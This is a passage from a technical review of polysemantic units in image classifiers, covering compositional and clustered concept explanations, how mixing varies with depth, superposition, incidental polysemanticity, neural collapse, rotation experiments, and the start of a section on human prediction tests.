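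There are far too many formulas to try them all, so the search begins with the ten single concepts that have the highest IoU for the unit. It extends each one with every possible further concept, keeps the ten best results, and repeats until the formulas reach a set length. The mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. For one unit with the single label "bullring", a longer formula that listed tennis courts, baseball fields and other sports grounds but excluded football fields raised the IoU from 0.05 to 0.17.

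The single labels had also made different units look alike. "Pool table" was the best single concept for 15 units. With formulas of three concepts, 97% of the descriptions applied to only one unit. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* cautions that longer formulas can raise IoU artificially. A longer formula has more ways to fit a region, so a higher IoU alone doesn't show how many concepts a unit responds to.

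Mu and Andreas therefore inspected 128 randomly chosen units and their ten-concept formulas by hand. They judged that 88 units, or 69%, had learned a meaningful combination, and that the other 31% were polysemantic. The 88 meaningful units fell into three groups:

- 50 had formulas whose words belong together, such as kinds of tower or things in a bathroom.
- 28 had formulas whose words seem unrelated but whose images share an appearance. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" describes a detector of vertical rails, for which Broden has no label.
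- 10 had learned a narrower version of a labelled concept, such as water that isn't blue.

The 31% is a useful estimate for this layer, but it depends on how much resemblance the judge is willing to see. Someone who judged only the words would probably call the 28 units with a shared appearance polysemantic, which would raise the share to 53%. Someone who was better at noticing common shapes might lower it by finding a shared appearance in a few of the 40 units now counted as polysemantic.

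### Mixed units and mistaken labels

Mu and Andreas also measured how often the network was right on images where each unit was active. Accuracy was higher for units whose formulas fitted well, with a correlation of 0.31, so the fit accounts for about a tenth of the variation in accuracy.

The evidence does not show that mixed units cause errors. IoU measures how well a formula fits a unit, and a formula such as "igloo OR clean room" could fit a polysemantic unit very well. Mu and Andreas also applied the method to a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, where the correlation between IoU and accuracy was −0.60. The units with the best-fitting formulas there tended to detect crude shortcuts, such as the word "nobody".

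Their edited photographs are better evidence that a mixed unit can affect a decision. They chose units with large weights to a class score, looked in the units' formulas for a concept that had little to do with the class, and edited a photograph accordingly. One unit that raises the score for "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a photograph of a corridor, the network's answer changed from "corridor" to "clean room".

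The igloo didn't have this effect on every one of the three other scene classifiers Mu and Andreas tried, so they regard it as a quirk of the network they had studied. An important unit for the "swimming hole" class responds to water that isn't blue, and making the water blue in a "swimming hole" photograph changed the answer to "grotto" in many of the networks. Since separately trained networks made the same mistake, Mu and Andreas suspect a bias in the training photographs.

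They chose these examples to illustrate the method and give no overall success rate. If the pasted object was too small, the network's answer did not change. Still, the igloo example shows that an unrelated concept in a unit's formula can change the answer.

### What happens below the highest activations

Mu and Andreas used the same threshold as Bau and colleagues, so their 31% figure describes only the top 0.5% of each unit's activations. *Clustered Compositional Explanations* analyzes the whole range of non-zero activations. It uses k-means to divide each unit's activations into five ranges, then searches for the best three-concept formula for each range. Most of its results come from a ResNet-18 that classifies scenes, the same kind of network Mu and Andreas used.

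The researchers again inspected 128 random units. They called a unit non-polysemantic only if the formulas for all five activation ranges were related, and by that test about 85% of the units were polysemantic. One polysemantic unit had formulas that included a windmill, a closet and an amusement park in different ranges. One non-polysemantic unit responded to streets in every range, in more specific settings as the activation rose. In a footnote, the researchers describe the evaluation as subjective and the numbers as an indication.

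Part of the increase from 31% to 85% is expected because the test is stricter. If each of the five ranges independently had a 31% chance of containing unrelated concepts, the chance that none did would be $0.69^5$, or about 16%, so 84% of units would fail. The ranges of a real unit aren't independent, and the test also compares ranges with one another, so the close match with 85% is partly luck. But the calculation shows that the figure could be this high even if the weaker activations were no more mixed than the strongest ones.

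In networks with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, the lowest of the five ranges covers the weakest activations, just above zero. In this range, 93% of units had a vague formula such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey", compared with 37% in the second-lowest range and 1% or less in the three higher ranges. The researchers found the same kinds of formula throughout untrained networks and concluded that the search returns them by default when activations follow no particular concept.

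If a default formula always counted as unrelated to the others, only about 7% of units could have passed. Since 15% passed, the researchers must have not counted the default formula against at least some units. The total could change a good deal depending on how lenient they were. A count that excluded the lowest activation range would be more informative, because a barely active unit contributes little to any class score.

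Still, 31% is likely too low if the question is simply what a unit responds to. Activations in the middle ranges are large enough to affect the class scores, and nearly all of them have specific formulas.

### Does polysemanticity rise with depth?

Mu and Andreas studied only one layer of their scene classifier, so their figure can't show whether mixed units become rarer with depth. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, scored the channels in the last two stages of a ResNet-50, layer3 and layer4, and reported that layer4 is clearly more polysemantic. Its median score is higher than three quarters of the scores in layer3.

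For each channel, they collected the 50 image patches that activated it most. They converted each patch into a list of numbers with CLIP, the network that places pictures and phrases in a common space. They then divided the patches into two to five clusters. The index combines three scores.

The score $S$ measures how well separated the clusters are. For each patch, $a$ is its average distance to the other patches in its cluster and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. $S$ is the average over all patches of

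$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The score $Q$ measures how closely the clusters match the class labels of the photographs that the patches come from:

$$Q = \frac{2\,I(y;l)}{H(y)+H(l)}$$

Here $y$ is the class label and $l$ is the cluster. $I(y;l)$ measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and $H$ measures how varied each is. $Q$ is 1 if clusters and classes match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

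The score $D$ measures how clearly CLIP matches the clusters to single phrases. CLIP compares the average of each cluster with 1,602 short phrases. $D$ is the gap in similarity between the best match and the next best, averaged over the clusters.

Gupta and Kumar then compare each score with values from randomised data. They convert the difference into a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means no better than chance, and multiply the three results:

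$$\text{PSI} = \hat{S}\cdot\hat{Q}\cdot\hat{D}$$

The randomisation for $S$ doesn't work as described. It rotates all the patches' positions in CLIP's space by the same random rotation $R$, which is supposed to destroy the clusters. But a rotation leaves every distance and angle as it was, since

$$(Rz_i)\cdot(Rz_j) = z_i\cdot z_j$$

for any two patches $z_i$ and $z_j$. $S$ depends only on distances, so the rotated data should give the same value as the real data, and $\hat{S}$ should be close to 0.5 for every channel. Gupta and Kumar themselves note that rotations preserve distances. They nevertheless report that $\hat{S}$ separates real channels in layer4 from randomised ones perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000. Either their program does something else, or it turns tiny accidental differences between runs of the clustering into large scores.

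$Q$ has a different problem. It can rise with depth even if mixing doesn't. Units near the output tend to respond to things that belong to particular classes, because those layers have learned to tell classes apart. The top patches of such a unit may form one cluster for each of two dog breeds. $Q$ would then be high, although most people would say that the unit detects dogs. A unit in layer3 that responds to stripes would have top patches from many classes, so its clusters would match the labels less well.

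$D$ doesn't depend on whether the clusters have different names, so two clusters that CLIP clearly identifies as dog faces would both add to it. Deeper units also respond to larger patches, which are more likely to show a whole object that CLIP can name. The highest-scoring channels fit this explanation, since those in layer3 respond to things like fur, stripes and latticework, and those in layer4 to things like dog faces, car wheels and bird wings.

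The rankings aren't very stable either. The correlation between rankings made with 40 and 50 patches per channel was only 0.42. When Gupta and Kumar changed the part of CLIP that encodes the phrases, the correlation between the old and new values of $D$ was about 0.21.

They also tried to confirm the clusters by editing photographs for ten high-scoring channels. The activation rose when they replaced the most active patch with another from the same cluster, and fell significantly when the replacement came from the channel's other cluster. They take this as evidence that the clusters are real. However, a unit that responds to both kinds of patch should stay highly active when one replaces the other, so the fall is hard to reconcile with the claim that these units are polysemantic.

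The index may still be useful for finding channels to examine more closely, such as one in layer4 whose top patches divide almost evenly between vertical columns and foliage. When used to compare depths, it mostly shows that top patches in layer4 are easier to sort by class and to name. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes a measure that doesn't use class labels. The measure divides a unit's top examples into two clusters, adds up the positions of the examples in each, and gives a high score if the two sums differ in meaning. Comparing layers with such a measure would be more convincing.

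### A horsecart between machines and animals

Whole classes don't become steadily purer with depth either. Hohman and colleagues counted how often each channel of InceptionV1 was among the most active for a class, and two classes are neighbours in a layer if their counts are similar. In the early layers, the neighbours of "horsecart" are machines, such as harvesters, threshers and snowploughs. In the middle layers they are animals, such as bison, wild boar and oxen. At the last convolutional layer they are machines again.

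A horsecart is part animal and part vehicle. Hohman and colleagues found channels for spoked wheels, people and horses' hips, and later in the network for horses' bodies with saddles and other gear. The horsecart class's neighbours in a given layer depend on which of these channels are most active there. This shows that a network can represent both parts of a class through to the final layers, and that the balance between them can shift more than once. It doesn't show that any one channel mixes horses with wheels, because the evidence concerns the class as a whole, not individual channels.

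Nguyen and colleagues applied multifaceted feature visualisation to single units at every depth of their AlexNet, including both hidden units and class units. For each hidden unit, they started with the 1,000 images or patches that activated it most, drawn from a set of 50,000 images.

In layers 1 and 2, the images for a unit hardly differed. From layer 3 upwards they differed increasingly, first in rotation and colour, then in the number of objects, and finally in content, such as a close-up of an ostrich's face versus a pair of ostriches in the distance. Units in hidden layers 6 and 7 often seemed to blend objects, as the underwater unit did. Layer 8 holds the class units, whose facets stayed within one class.

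On this evidence, mixing increases up to the layer before the output and then drops. The drop is weak evidence about the effect of depth, because layer 8 is the only layer whose units have labels to match. The increase at layer 6 may also be partly due to the network's design. The first five layers are convolutional, so each of their units responds to a patch of the picture, while a unit in layer 6 or 7 receives input from the whole picture and can more easily combine objects. ResNet-50 has no hidden layers like 6 and 7.

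Nguyen and colleagues were also unsure whether the blends were real. They used a fixed number of clusters, so one cluster may have contained both turtles and divers, in which case the blend would have come from the averaged starting image. In some cases the synthesized image did not resemble its starting image at all. For one hidden unit, the synthesis produced a yellow dog whether it started from a white photocopier or a truck.

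### Easier to name and still mixed

These findings conflict less than they seem to because they come from different tests. Workers in the *Network Dissection* check judged whether one phrase fit most of a unit's top patches, while Mu and Andreas judged whether any of the concepts in a unit's formula were unrelated. A unit with ten top patches of dogs and five of cars counts as a good dog detector under the first test and as polysemantic under the second.

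The share of units with a good label can rise with depth while the share of mixed units stays the same or rises too. Many early units, like the edge detectors in InceptionV1, are hard to name only because they respond to patterns that people have few words for. Hohman and colleagues found five channels in InceptionV1 that respond to irrelevant features, such as the frame of the image, in every class they examined. All five are in the first two of the nine layers they studied. Later units respond to nameable things such as dogs, wheels and towers, but a unit can respond to two nameable things as easily as to one.

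There is also no agreed standard for deciding which count is right. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) points out that researchers have no direct access to the features a network uses, so they rely on substitutes such as top-activating examples or another AI model's judgement. The study does not treat "polysemantic" as a formally defined term, and it uses its own measure only to compare groups of units. The 31% and 85% above also seem best read as results of particular tests, since a network has no single true rate of mixing for both to estimate.

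### Vision transformers and other recent networks

Most of these measurements come from convolutional networks designed before 2017. Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and let information pass between any two patches in every layer. There is still little evidence on how the frequency of mixed units changes with depth in vision transformers.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) comes closest to comparing layers. It examines DINO, a vision network trained without class labels, on a dataset of bird photographs. One of its two measures is the monosemanticity score, which comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025). The score averages the similarity between pairs of images, giving more weight to images that activate the unit strongly. It can include every image in a large set,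 so there is no need to choose a number of top-activating images.

The other measure uses a language model to write an explanation of each unit and simulate its activations. On both measures, layers before the last one scored best. The researchers conclude that earlier layers hold purer concepts. This agrees in direction with Gupta and Kumar's result, and it doesn't depend on class labels.

This evidence has three limitations. The dataset contains only birds, so it can't reveal a unit that responds to both birds and cars. The calculation also failed to give a value more often in earlier layers, which makes the averages for those layers less reliable. And because DINO isn't trained to classify, its last layer serves a different purpose from the penultimate layer of an ImageNet classifier.

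In *VISIONLOGIC*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) provide counts from the penultimate layer of four ImageNet classifiers, the transformers ViT-B/16 and Swin-T and the convolutional networks ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Base. For each photograph, they sorted the units by their contributions $w_{ci}a_i$ to the winning class, from largest to smallest. They then added the units' contributions to the scores one unit at a time until the network's original answer had the highest score. The units they needed are the selected units for that photograph.

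The selected sets were small, with a median of one unit for ResNet-50, three for ViT-B/16, four for ConvNeXt-Base and seven for Swin-T. Some units appeared in the sets of many classes. One unit in Swin-T was selected in at least 1% of the photographs for each of 327 classes, and one in ConvNeXt-Base for each of 534 classes, more than half of those in ImageNet. The ConvNeXt-Base unit was selected in at least 5% of the photographs for 465 of its classes.

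It is hard to think of a nameable object that would help to identify 534 different classes. A unit selected in that many classes must respond either to something very general or to many different things, and we can't tell which from the counts. Such units are extreme cases, and others were selected in only a few classes. Positive and negative activations are counted separately because units in some of these networks can have negative activations. A single unit may therefore have one meaning when its activation is high and another when it is strongly negative.

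To find out what the shared units respond to, Geng and colleagues blurred parts of photographs until a unit's activation fell past the threshold for the class, then looked at what they had blurred. One ResNet-50 unit responded to both fox ears and church tops. Both are triangular, which Geng and colleagues suggest may be why the network uses one unit for them. In the examples they inspected, ViT-B/16 tended to use more units for a concept than ResNet-50 did. They judged these cases by eye and don't report what percentage of units are polysemantic in any of the four networks.

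*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) generated a set of images for each of 100 randomly chosen units and had them rated automatically for interpretability. Only 28% of the units passed. The researchers consider this consistent with superposition, but the test does not measure mixing directly. A unit could also fail because the generated images were poor or because it responds to a single pattern that has no name.

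## Why do deep layers keep units that mix concepts?

Training adjusts a classifier's weights to make the loss as small as possible. For one photograph, the usual loss is $-\log p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class. That probability depends only on the class scores. Two networks that give the same scores for every photograph therefore have the same loss, even if every unit in one has an obvious meaning and the units in the other mix concepts.

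A small invented classifier makes this concrete. It has two units in its penultimate layer and three classes: cat, umbrella and car.

| Picture | Activations $(a_1, a_2)$ | Cat score $a_1-a_2$ | Umbrella score $a_2-a_1$ | Car score $a_1+a_2-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Umbrella | (0, 1) | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The correct class has the highest score in every row, even though unit 1 fires for both cats and cars, and unit 2 fires for both umbrellas and cars. The probability of the correct class is only 67% for the cat and the umbrella and 58% for the car, but multiplying all the weights and offsets by ten raises all three above 99.9% without changing the activations. Training can therefore bring the loss close to zero while both units remain mixed. A third unit would allow one unit per class but would hardly improve the classifier.

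With this arrangement, if a cat sits under an umbrella and both units respond, the activations are (1, 1) and the classifier wrongly labels the picture "car". This error matters only if cats and umbrellas often appear in the same picture.

The example explains why training doesn't remove mixed units, but not why they form. Cue-mixing units form largely because their cues appear together in the training photographs, as hands and tench do. Cats and cars aren't connected in this way, and researchers have proposed several explanations for units that combine them.

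### Storing more features than units

The leading explanation is superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied it in very small networks trained on artificial data. A feature here is any property of the input that a network might usefully store, such as a curve or a floppy ear. Researchers can choose the features in artificial data, whereas nobody has a full list of the features in a real classifier.

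Their network receives a list $f$ of $n$ feature values, squeezes it into a smaller number $m$ of activations $a$, and tries to reconstruct the list:

$$a = Wf, \qquad f' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top a + b)$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction in activation space that represents feature $i$. To reconstruct the features, the model multiplies the activations by the transpose of $W$, adds the offsets $b$, and applies a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Each feature is absent with a fixed probability and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared error of the reconstruction, with each feature's error weighted by its importance $I_i$.

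How the network stored five features in two activations depended on how rare the features were. When all five were always present, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Without the ReLU this doesn't happen, and the loss shows why. Up to constants, the loss of the purely linear version is

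$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2$$

The first sum is the error from leaving features out, and a feature whose direction has length 1 adds nothing to it. The second is interference, the error from reading one feature and also picking up others whose directions overlap with it. Elhage and colleagues explain that in the linear network, interference always outweighs the benefit of storing more than $m$ features.

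The ReLU can remove false readings, as the pentagon shows. Its five directions have length 1 and are spaced 72° apart. If only feature 1 is present, at full strength, reading along each direction gives 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the other two. Adding an offset of −0.31 and then applying the ReLU sets all four false readings to zero and leaves 0.69 for feature 1, which is still correctly identified, though its reading is too low.

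Now suppose that features 1 and 3 are both present. They point in nearly opposite directions, so each gets a value of only 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them, gets 0.62. After the offset and the ReLU, only feature 2 is left, so the network detects a feature that is absent from the input, as a classifier does when it calls a cat under an umbrella a car.

How much harm such errors do depends on how often features occur together. If each of the five is present in 20% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are present in 26% of inputs. That figure falls to 8% if each is present in 10% of inputs, and to 0.1% if each is present in 1%. Making features ten times rarer cuts the benefit of storing one of them by a factor of ten, but cuts how often any two occur together by a factor of a hundred, so for rare enough features the benefit outweighs the harm. *From Approximation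 to Emergence* (2026) therefore calls rare features the natural candidates for superposition and suggests that frequent ones may require cleaner directions. By this reasoning, ImageNet has many candidates, since each of its 1,000 classes accounts for about one photograph in a thousand.

A large layer can also fit far more nearly perpendicular directions than a plane can. In a layer of $m$ units, at most $m$ directions can be exactly perpendicular to each other, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with $m$. In a layer of 2,048 units, two directions chosen at random typically overlap by about 0.02, on a scale where identical directions overlap by 1.

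### From overlapping directions to mixed units

The pentagon shows that features can share a space, but it doesn't show that any one unit mixes them. In this first toy network, rotating all the hidden activations and adjusting the weights to match gives exactly the same outputs, so asking what a particular unit stands for makes little sense. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a second ReLU, which acts on each hidden unit separately.

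With ten features and five units, every unit then stood for one feature as long as features were present at least about half the time. When they were present between 20% and 50% of the time, the three most important features kept their own units and the next three shared two. The description of this code fits the directions (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (1, 1), which the ReLU turns into the activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Those are the activations of the invented cat, umbrella and car classifier. When features were present 8% of the time or less, all five units were mixed. (For each setting the researchers trained 1,000 networks and showed the one with the lowest loss, so a typical run may look less tidy.)

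A third toy network had to compute the absolute value of 100 features with 40 hidden units. Many of its units had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several others. Nearly all of such a unit's highest activations come from its main feature, while its lower ones come from a mixture. Elhage and colleagues compare this pattern with findings on language models. The pattern would also help explain why researchers counted more polysemantic units in scene classifiers when they included weaker activations, although part of that difference came from a stricter test.

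A later layer can still use mixed units because it combines the activations of several. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* gives a hypothetical example in which one unit responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and another responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. Their sum can push a car unit in the next layer over its threshold only when both are active.

The step from activations to class scores is different, because no ReLU follows it. A classifier can tolerate this because it only has to give the correct class a higher score than the others, not reconstruct its features. A little interference in the 999 wrong scores does no harm if the correct score is well ahead. The invented classifier, for example, works without a final ReLU. Reconstructing features without a ReLU can be much harder. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition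 in Neural Networks* that when two rare features are stored in a single dimension, a readout with a ReLU can recover both almost perfectly, while any purely linear readout leaves at least half of the variation in each unexplained.

### How a layer divides its capacity

If a layer stores more features than it has units, some units must respond to several features. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours in two units. Red has the direction (1, 0), and green and blue lie 120° to either side of it, so red raises the first unit while green and blue both lower it. How much room each feature gets remains an open question.

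*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) treats this as the division of a budget. The capacity of feature $i$ is

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i\cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

where the sum runs over all features, including $i$ itself. A feature whose direction is at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, which amounts to a dimension of its own. Each feature in an opposite pair has 0.5, and each feature in the pentagon has 0.4. The capacities of all the features can never add up to more than the number of units, so five features at 0.4 use up exactly the two dimensions they share.

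According to Shi and colleagues, the best way to divide the model's dimensions among features depends on the features' kurtosis, the average of $f_i^4$ divided by the square of the average of $f_i^2$. Kurtosis is high when a feature is usually near zero and occasionally large. Features of middling importance can receive a fraction of a dimension when kurtosis is above 3, but below 3 each feature gets a whole dimension or none. For a feature that is usually 0 and otherwise +1 or −1 with equal chance, kurtosis is one divided by the share of inputs in which the feature is present, so sharing becomes worthwhile when that share is less than a third. Shi and colleagues warn against applying the threshold to other networks, because it depends on features being independent and centred on zero, and it describes the best possible solution, which training may not reach.

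The penultimate layer of a classifier may not be short of capacity. In ResNet-50, it has 2,048 units and the network computes only 1,000 class scores from them. Since each score is a weighted sum of the activations, at most 1,000 independent combinations of activations can affect the answer. In principle, the network could give each class its own unit and have 1,048 left over. Superposition is more plausible in earlier layers, which have to represent parts, textures and surroundings as well as classes. The penultimate layer may inherit some of that mixing, but the need to fit in enough features doesn't by itself explain why its units are mixed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still lists superposition among the field's hypotheses.

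### Units shared by accident

Lecomte and colleagues (2024) show in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that mixed units can also form when a network has more units than concepts, which they call incidental polysemanticity. Because the weights are random before training, some unit happens to respond slightly more to dogs than the others do, and training strengthens that response until the unit detects dogs. If the same unit also happens to have the strongest initial response to aeroplanes, training may strengthen both responses.

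The process needs something that concentrates each feature in a single unit. In the models studied, this can be either regularisation (an extra penalty in the loss that favours few active units) or random noise in the units. Without either, a feature could stay spread over many units.

The arithmetic is that of shared birthdays. If each of $n$ features is equally likely to start out strongest in any of $m$ units, two given features coincide with probability $1/m$, and the expected number of coinciding pairs is

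$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2m}$$

With 1,000 features and 2,048 units, about 244 pairs of features would share a unit by chance, even though giving each feature its own unit would leave more than half of the units unused. If both features in a pair push the unit in the same direction, each is mistaken for the other, which creates pressure during training to separate them. If they push it in opposite directions and a ReLU removes the resulting negative values, the sharing causes no error and can persist.

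This account, too, works best for features that seldom appear together. If dogs and aeroplanes often shared a picture, their opposite effects on the unit would cancel out and raise the loss. Unlike in superposition, though, the mixing brings no benefit. The network would do just as well with the two features in separate units, but nothing in training pushes it to separate them.

Shi and colleagues report that Lecomte and colleagues established the mechanism in simplified settings and also observed it in trained models. It is harder to say how much of the mixing in an ImageNet classifier the mechanism explains, partly because standard training usually penalises large weights rather than active units. Some real cases also look too orderly to be chance. The ResNet-50 unit that responds to fox ears and church tops combines two triangular shapes, and random initialisation gives no reason to expect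 that similarity.

### Equal distances between classes

In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described a pattern in the penultimate layers of image classifiers and named it neural collapse. It appears when training continues after the network classifies nearly every training photograph correctly. The activations for photographs of one class draw together around their average. The class averages move towards being equally far apart and equally far from their common centre, so three classes approach an equilateral triangle and four approach a regular tetrahedron.

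For $C$ classes, seen from the common centre, the cosine of the angle between any two averages is

$$-\frac{1}{C-1}$$

With 1,000 classes the cosine is about −0.001, so the averages are almost at right angles to each other. This arrangement needs $C-1$ dimensions, and ResNet-50 has more than enough.

The pattern fixes the distances between the classes but not how the arrangement is rotated relative to the units. In the invented classifier, changing the car's activations from (1, 1) to about (1.37, 1.37) would put all three classes the same distance apart, and each unit would still fire for two of them. With enough units, a network could also satisfy the pattern by using one unit per class. The classes can therefore be ideally separated whether each unit responds to one class or to several.

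This account explains why mixed units persist through training better than it explains any particular mixture. It also describes an end state, complete collapse, that real classifiers only partly reach. After complete collapse, every photograph of a tench would produce the same activations, whether or not it showed hands. Neuhaus and colleagues found substantial differences within a class, including the hummingbird feeders, so the classifiers they studied had kept much more information than the class averages.

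### Rotating a layer

If units have no special status, randomly rotating a layer's activation space should leave as many nameable units as before. Zhou, Bau and colleagues tested this in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), partly because earlier work had reported no difference between single units and random combinations of units. They took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes and replaced their activations $a$ with $Qa$, where $Q$ is a random rotation. Each new "unit" is then a weighted sum of all the old ones. They counted the concepts that had at least one detector, using the test from the original *Network Dissection*.

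After the layer's representation was rotated, its individual units detected 80% fewer distinct concepts. With partial rotations, the number fell further the more the layer was turned. Ten repeats of the full rotation on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet, lowered the number in both.

A rotation destroys no information, since the next layer can undo it. If the next layer multiplies the activations by weights $V$, changing those weights to $VQ^\top$ gives

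$$(VQ^\top)(Qa) = Va$$

and every later result stays the same. Zhou and colleagues also checked that a network can learn to use a rotated layer. They froze the convolutional layers of a scene classifier, reset the layers above and trained those again. Accuracy was 50.3% at the start, 51.9% after retraining on the original activations and 51.7% after retraining on rotated ones.

The units of a trained network are easier for people to interpret than other sets of directions, but the layers above can do nearly as well with another set. Units are probably easier to interpret because a ReLU acts on each one separately. For example, a ReLU turns two units with values (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the values by 45° first gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The two results differ, so a network can't freely swap its units for rotated ones where the ReLU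 acts. Elhage and colleagues call such a set of directions a privileged basis. It favors features that line up with single units, although other pressures can outweigh this effect.

The experiment shows that single units match concepts much better than random directions do, but not that each unit represents only one concept. A random direction mixes all 256 units, so it is a weak comparison, and single units usually did worse than the combinations that Fong and Vedaldi trained for particular concepts. The rotated layer also shows that units can become mixed without any new superposition, because the rotation removes most of the nameable units while preserving every angle between feature directions. A count of mixed units therefore can't establish superposition by itself. For this reason, Shi and colleagues define superposition by overlapping directions from which the features can be recovered,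 rather than by what single units respond to.

Ordinary training choices can also weaken the alignment. Zhou and colleagues retrained the scene classifier with batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales each unit's activations during training. Accuracy was 50.5%, compared with about 50.0% without it, but the number of nameable concepts fell significantly. They suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for the network to rotate its layers as it learns. Later networks such as ResNet-50 use batch normalisation throughout, so this might be one reason for mixed units that has little to do with a shortage of room. However, ResNets had the most detectors of the architectures they compared, so other factors must also affect the alignment.

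### Are directions the right building blocks?

All of these accounts assume that a feature corresponds to a direction, and that moving further along it means more of the same feature. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* disputes this for networks with ReLUs. Doubling all the activations in a layer of a purely linear network would double the class scores and leave their order unchanged, but in a ReLU network it pushes some later units over their thresholds, which can change what the later layers represent. Scaling up the activations in one layer of InceptionV1 for a picture of a cougar changed the network's answer to "cheetah", although the direction of the activations stayed the same.

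They propose describing the network by regions instead. A flat boundary divides a ReLU unit's input space into a side where the unit is on and a side where it is off. Together, the boundaries of all the units cut the space into many-sided cells called polytopes. No unit switches on or off within a cell, so the rest of the network reduces to a single linear formula with offsets there. A direction can then have different meanings in different groups of cells. They report that in experiments on image classifiers and language models, groups of cells had a single meaning even where directions did not, and boundaries were denser where the meaning changed.

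Describing a network by its cells is complex because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of units, and the input to the late InceptionV1 layer they examined has 40,768 dimensions. They also concede that scaling often leads to a related class, as with the two big cats, and that directions may only need a correction for the range of activations in which they keep their meaning.

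The objection is much weaker at the penultimate layer. Only the weighted sums and the softmax follow that layer, so doubling the activations doubles every score apart from its offset and rarely changes the order of the classes. The objection matters more for explanations that trace a decision back through the earlier layers, where each step passes through another set of thresholds.

### What should happen in larger networks?

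The accounts differ most clearly on what adding units should do. Under superposition, the effect depends on how many useful features the layer still lacks room to store. In one of the toy experiments of Elhage and colleagues, with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions, doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of stored features, so the number of features per dimension stayed the same. If the number of useful features is limited, a wide enough layer can give each one its own unit. The researchers leave open which case applies to real networks.

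Adding capacity may give a whole dimension to a feature that had half of one, and half a dimension to a less important feature that had none. If features share units by accident, the number of shared units falls only slowly as capacity grows. Doubling the number of units halves the expected number of pairs of features that share a unit, and with 1,000 features it would take about 500,000 units to bring that number down to one. Neural collapse gives no reason to expect cleaner units at any width.

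Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of width on real image classifiers by removing AlexNet's fully connected layers, widening the last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units and training the network on scenes. Accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of the original, but the network had detectors for many more concepts. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 and 2,048 units, did not significantly increase the number of concepts detected.

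The initial rise fits superposition, because features that had shared a unit may have separated. But it would also occur if the extra units were just as mixed as the old ones and simply matched a few more concepts on the list. For the later plateau, Zhou and colleagues suggest either a limit on AlexNet's ability to separate concepts or a limit on how many are useful for recognising scenes. The second would mean that the supply of features had run out. What the test lacks is a count of the mixed units at each width. (Whether people find the units of larger classifiers easier to read is a separate question, which needs tests with people.)

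Evidence on depth gives weak grounds for choosing between superposition and the accident account. Elhage and colleagues state that the share of polysemantic units in InceptionV1 rises towards the output, and suggest that later features are rarer, as a floppy ear is rarer than an edge. Both accounts predict more mixing for rarer features. On the accident account, this is because rare features occur together less often, so an accidental pairing does less harm. The measurements of how mixing changes with depth are also too inconsistent to support much theory.

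A better way to tell accident from superposition would be to train the same classifier several times from different random starts and compare which concepts share a unit. If the pairings are accidental, cats should share a unit with cars in one network and with something else in another. Zhou and colleagues trained their scene classifier from three further random starts and found detectors for a similar number of concepts each time, but their counts don't show which concepts shared a unit.

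The most precise numerical test of superposition at scale comes from language models. According to Shi and colleagues, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that if a network stores many overlapping features, its loss should fall in proportion to $1/m$ as its width $m$ grows. In a set of openly available language models, the loss fell roughly as $1/m^{0.91}$. Shi and colleagues accept this as support for superposition in the part of those models that chooses the next word, but say it doesn't show what drives the loss in the rest of the network. Image classifiers may behave differently, since a language model chooses among tens of thousands of word pieces, while ResNet-50 has more units in its last hidden layer than classes.

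## Can people tell what a mixed unit responds to?

People who look at a unit's top-activating images can usually think of a description, but the description may be wrong. The workers who checked Network Dissection's labels only had to say whether a phrase fitted the images in front of them. Predicting how a unit will respond to new images is harder, and several studies since 2020 have tested whether people can do it. People do much better than chance, but a good score is weak evidence that a unit responds to only one thing.

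### Choosing between two images

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the experiment that most later studies build on. A participant sees nine images that strongly activate a unit on one side of the screen and nine that activate it least on the other. Between them are two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range. The participant picks the one that seems more likely to activate the unit and says how confident they are. Guessing gives a score of 50%.

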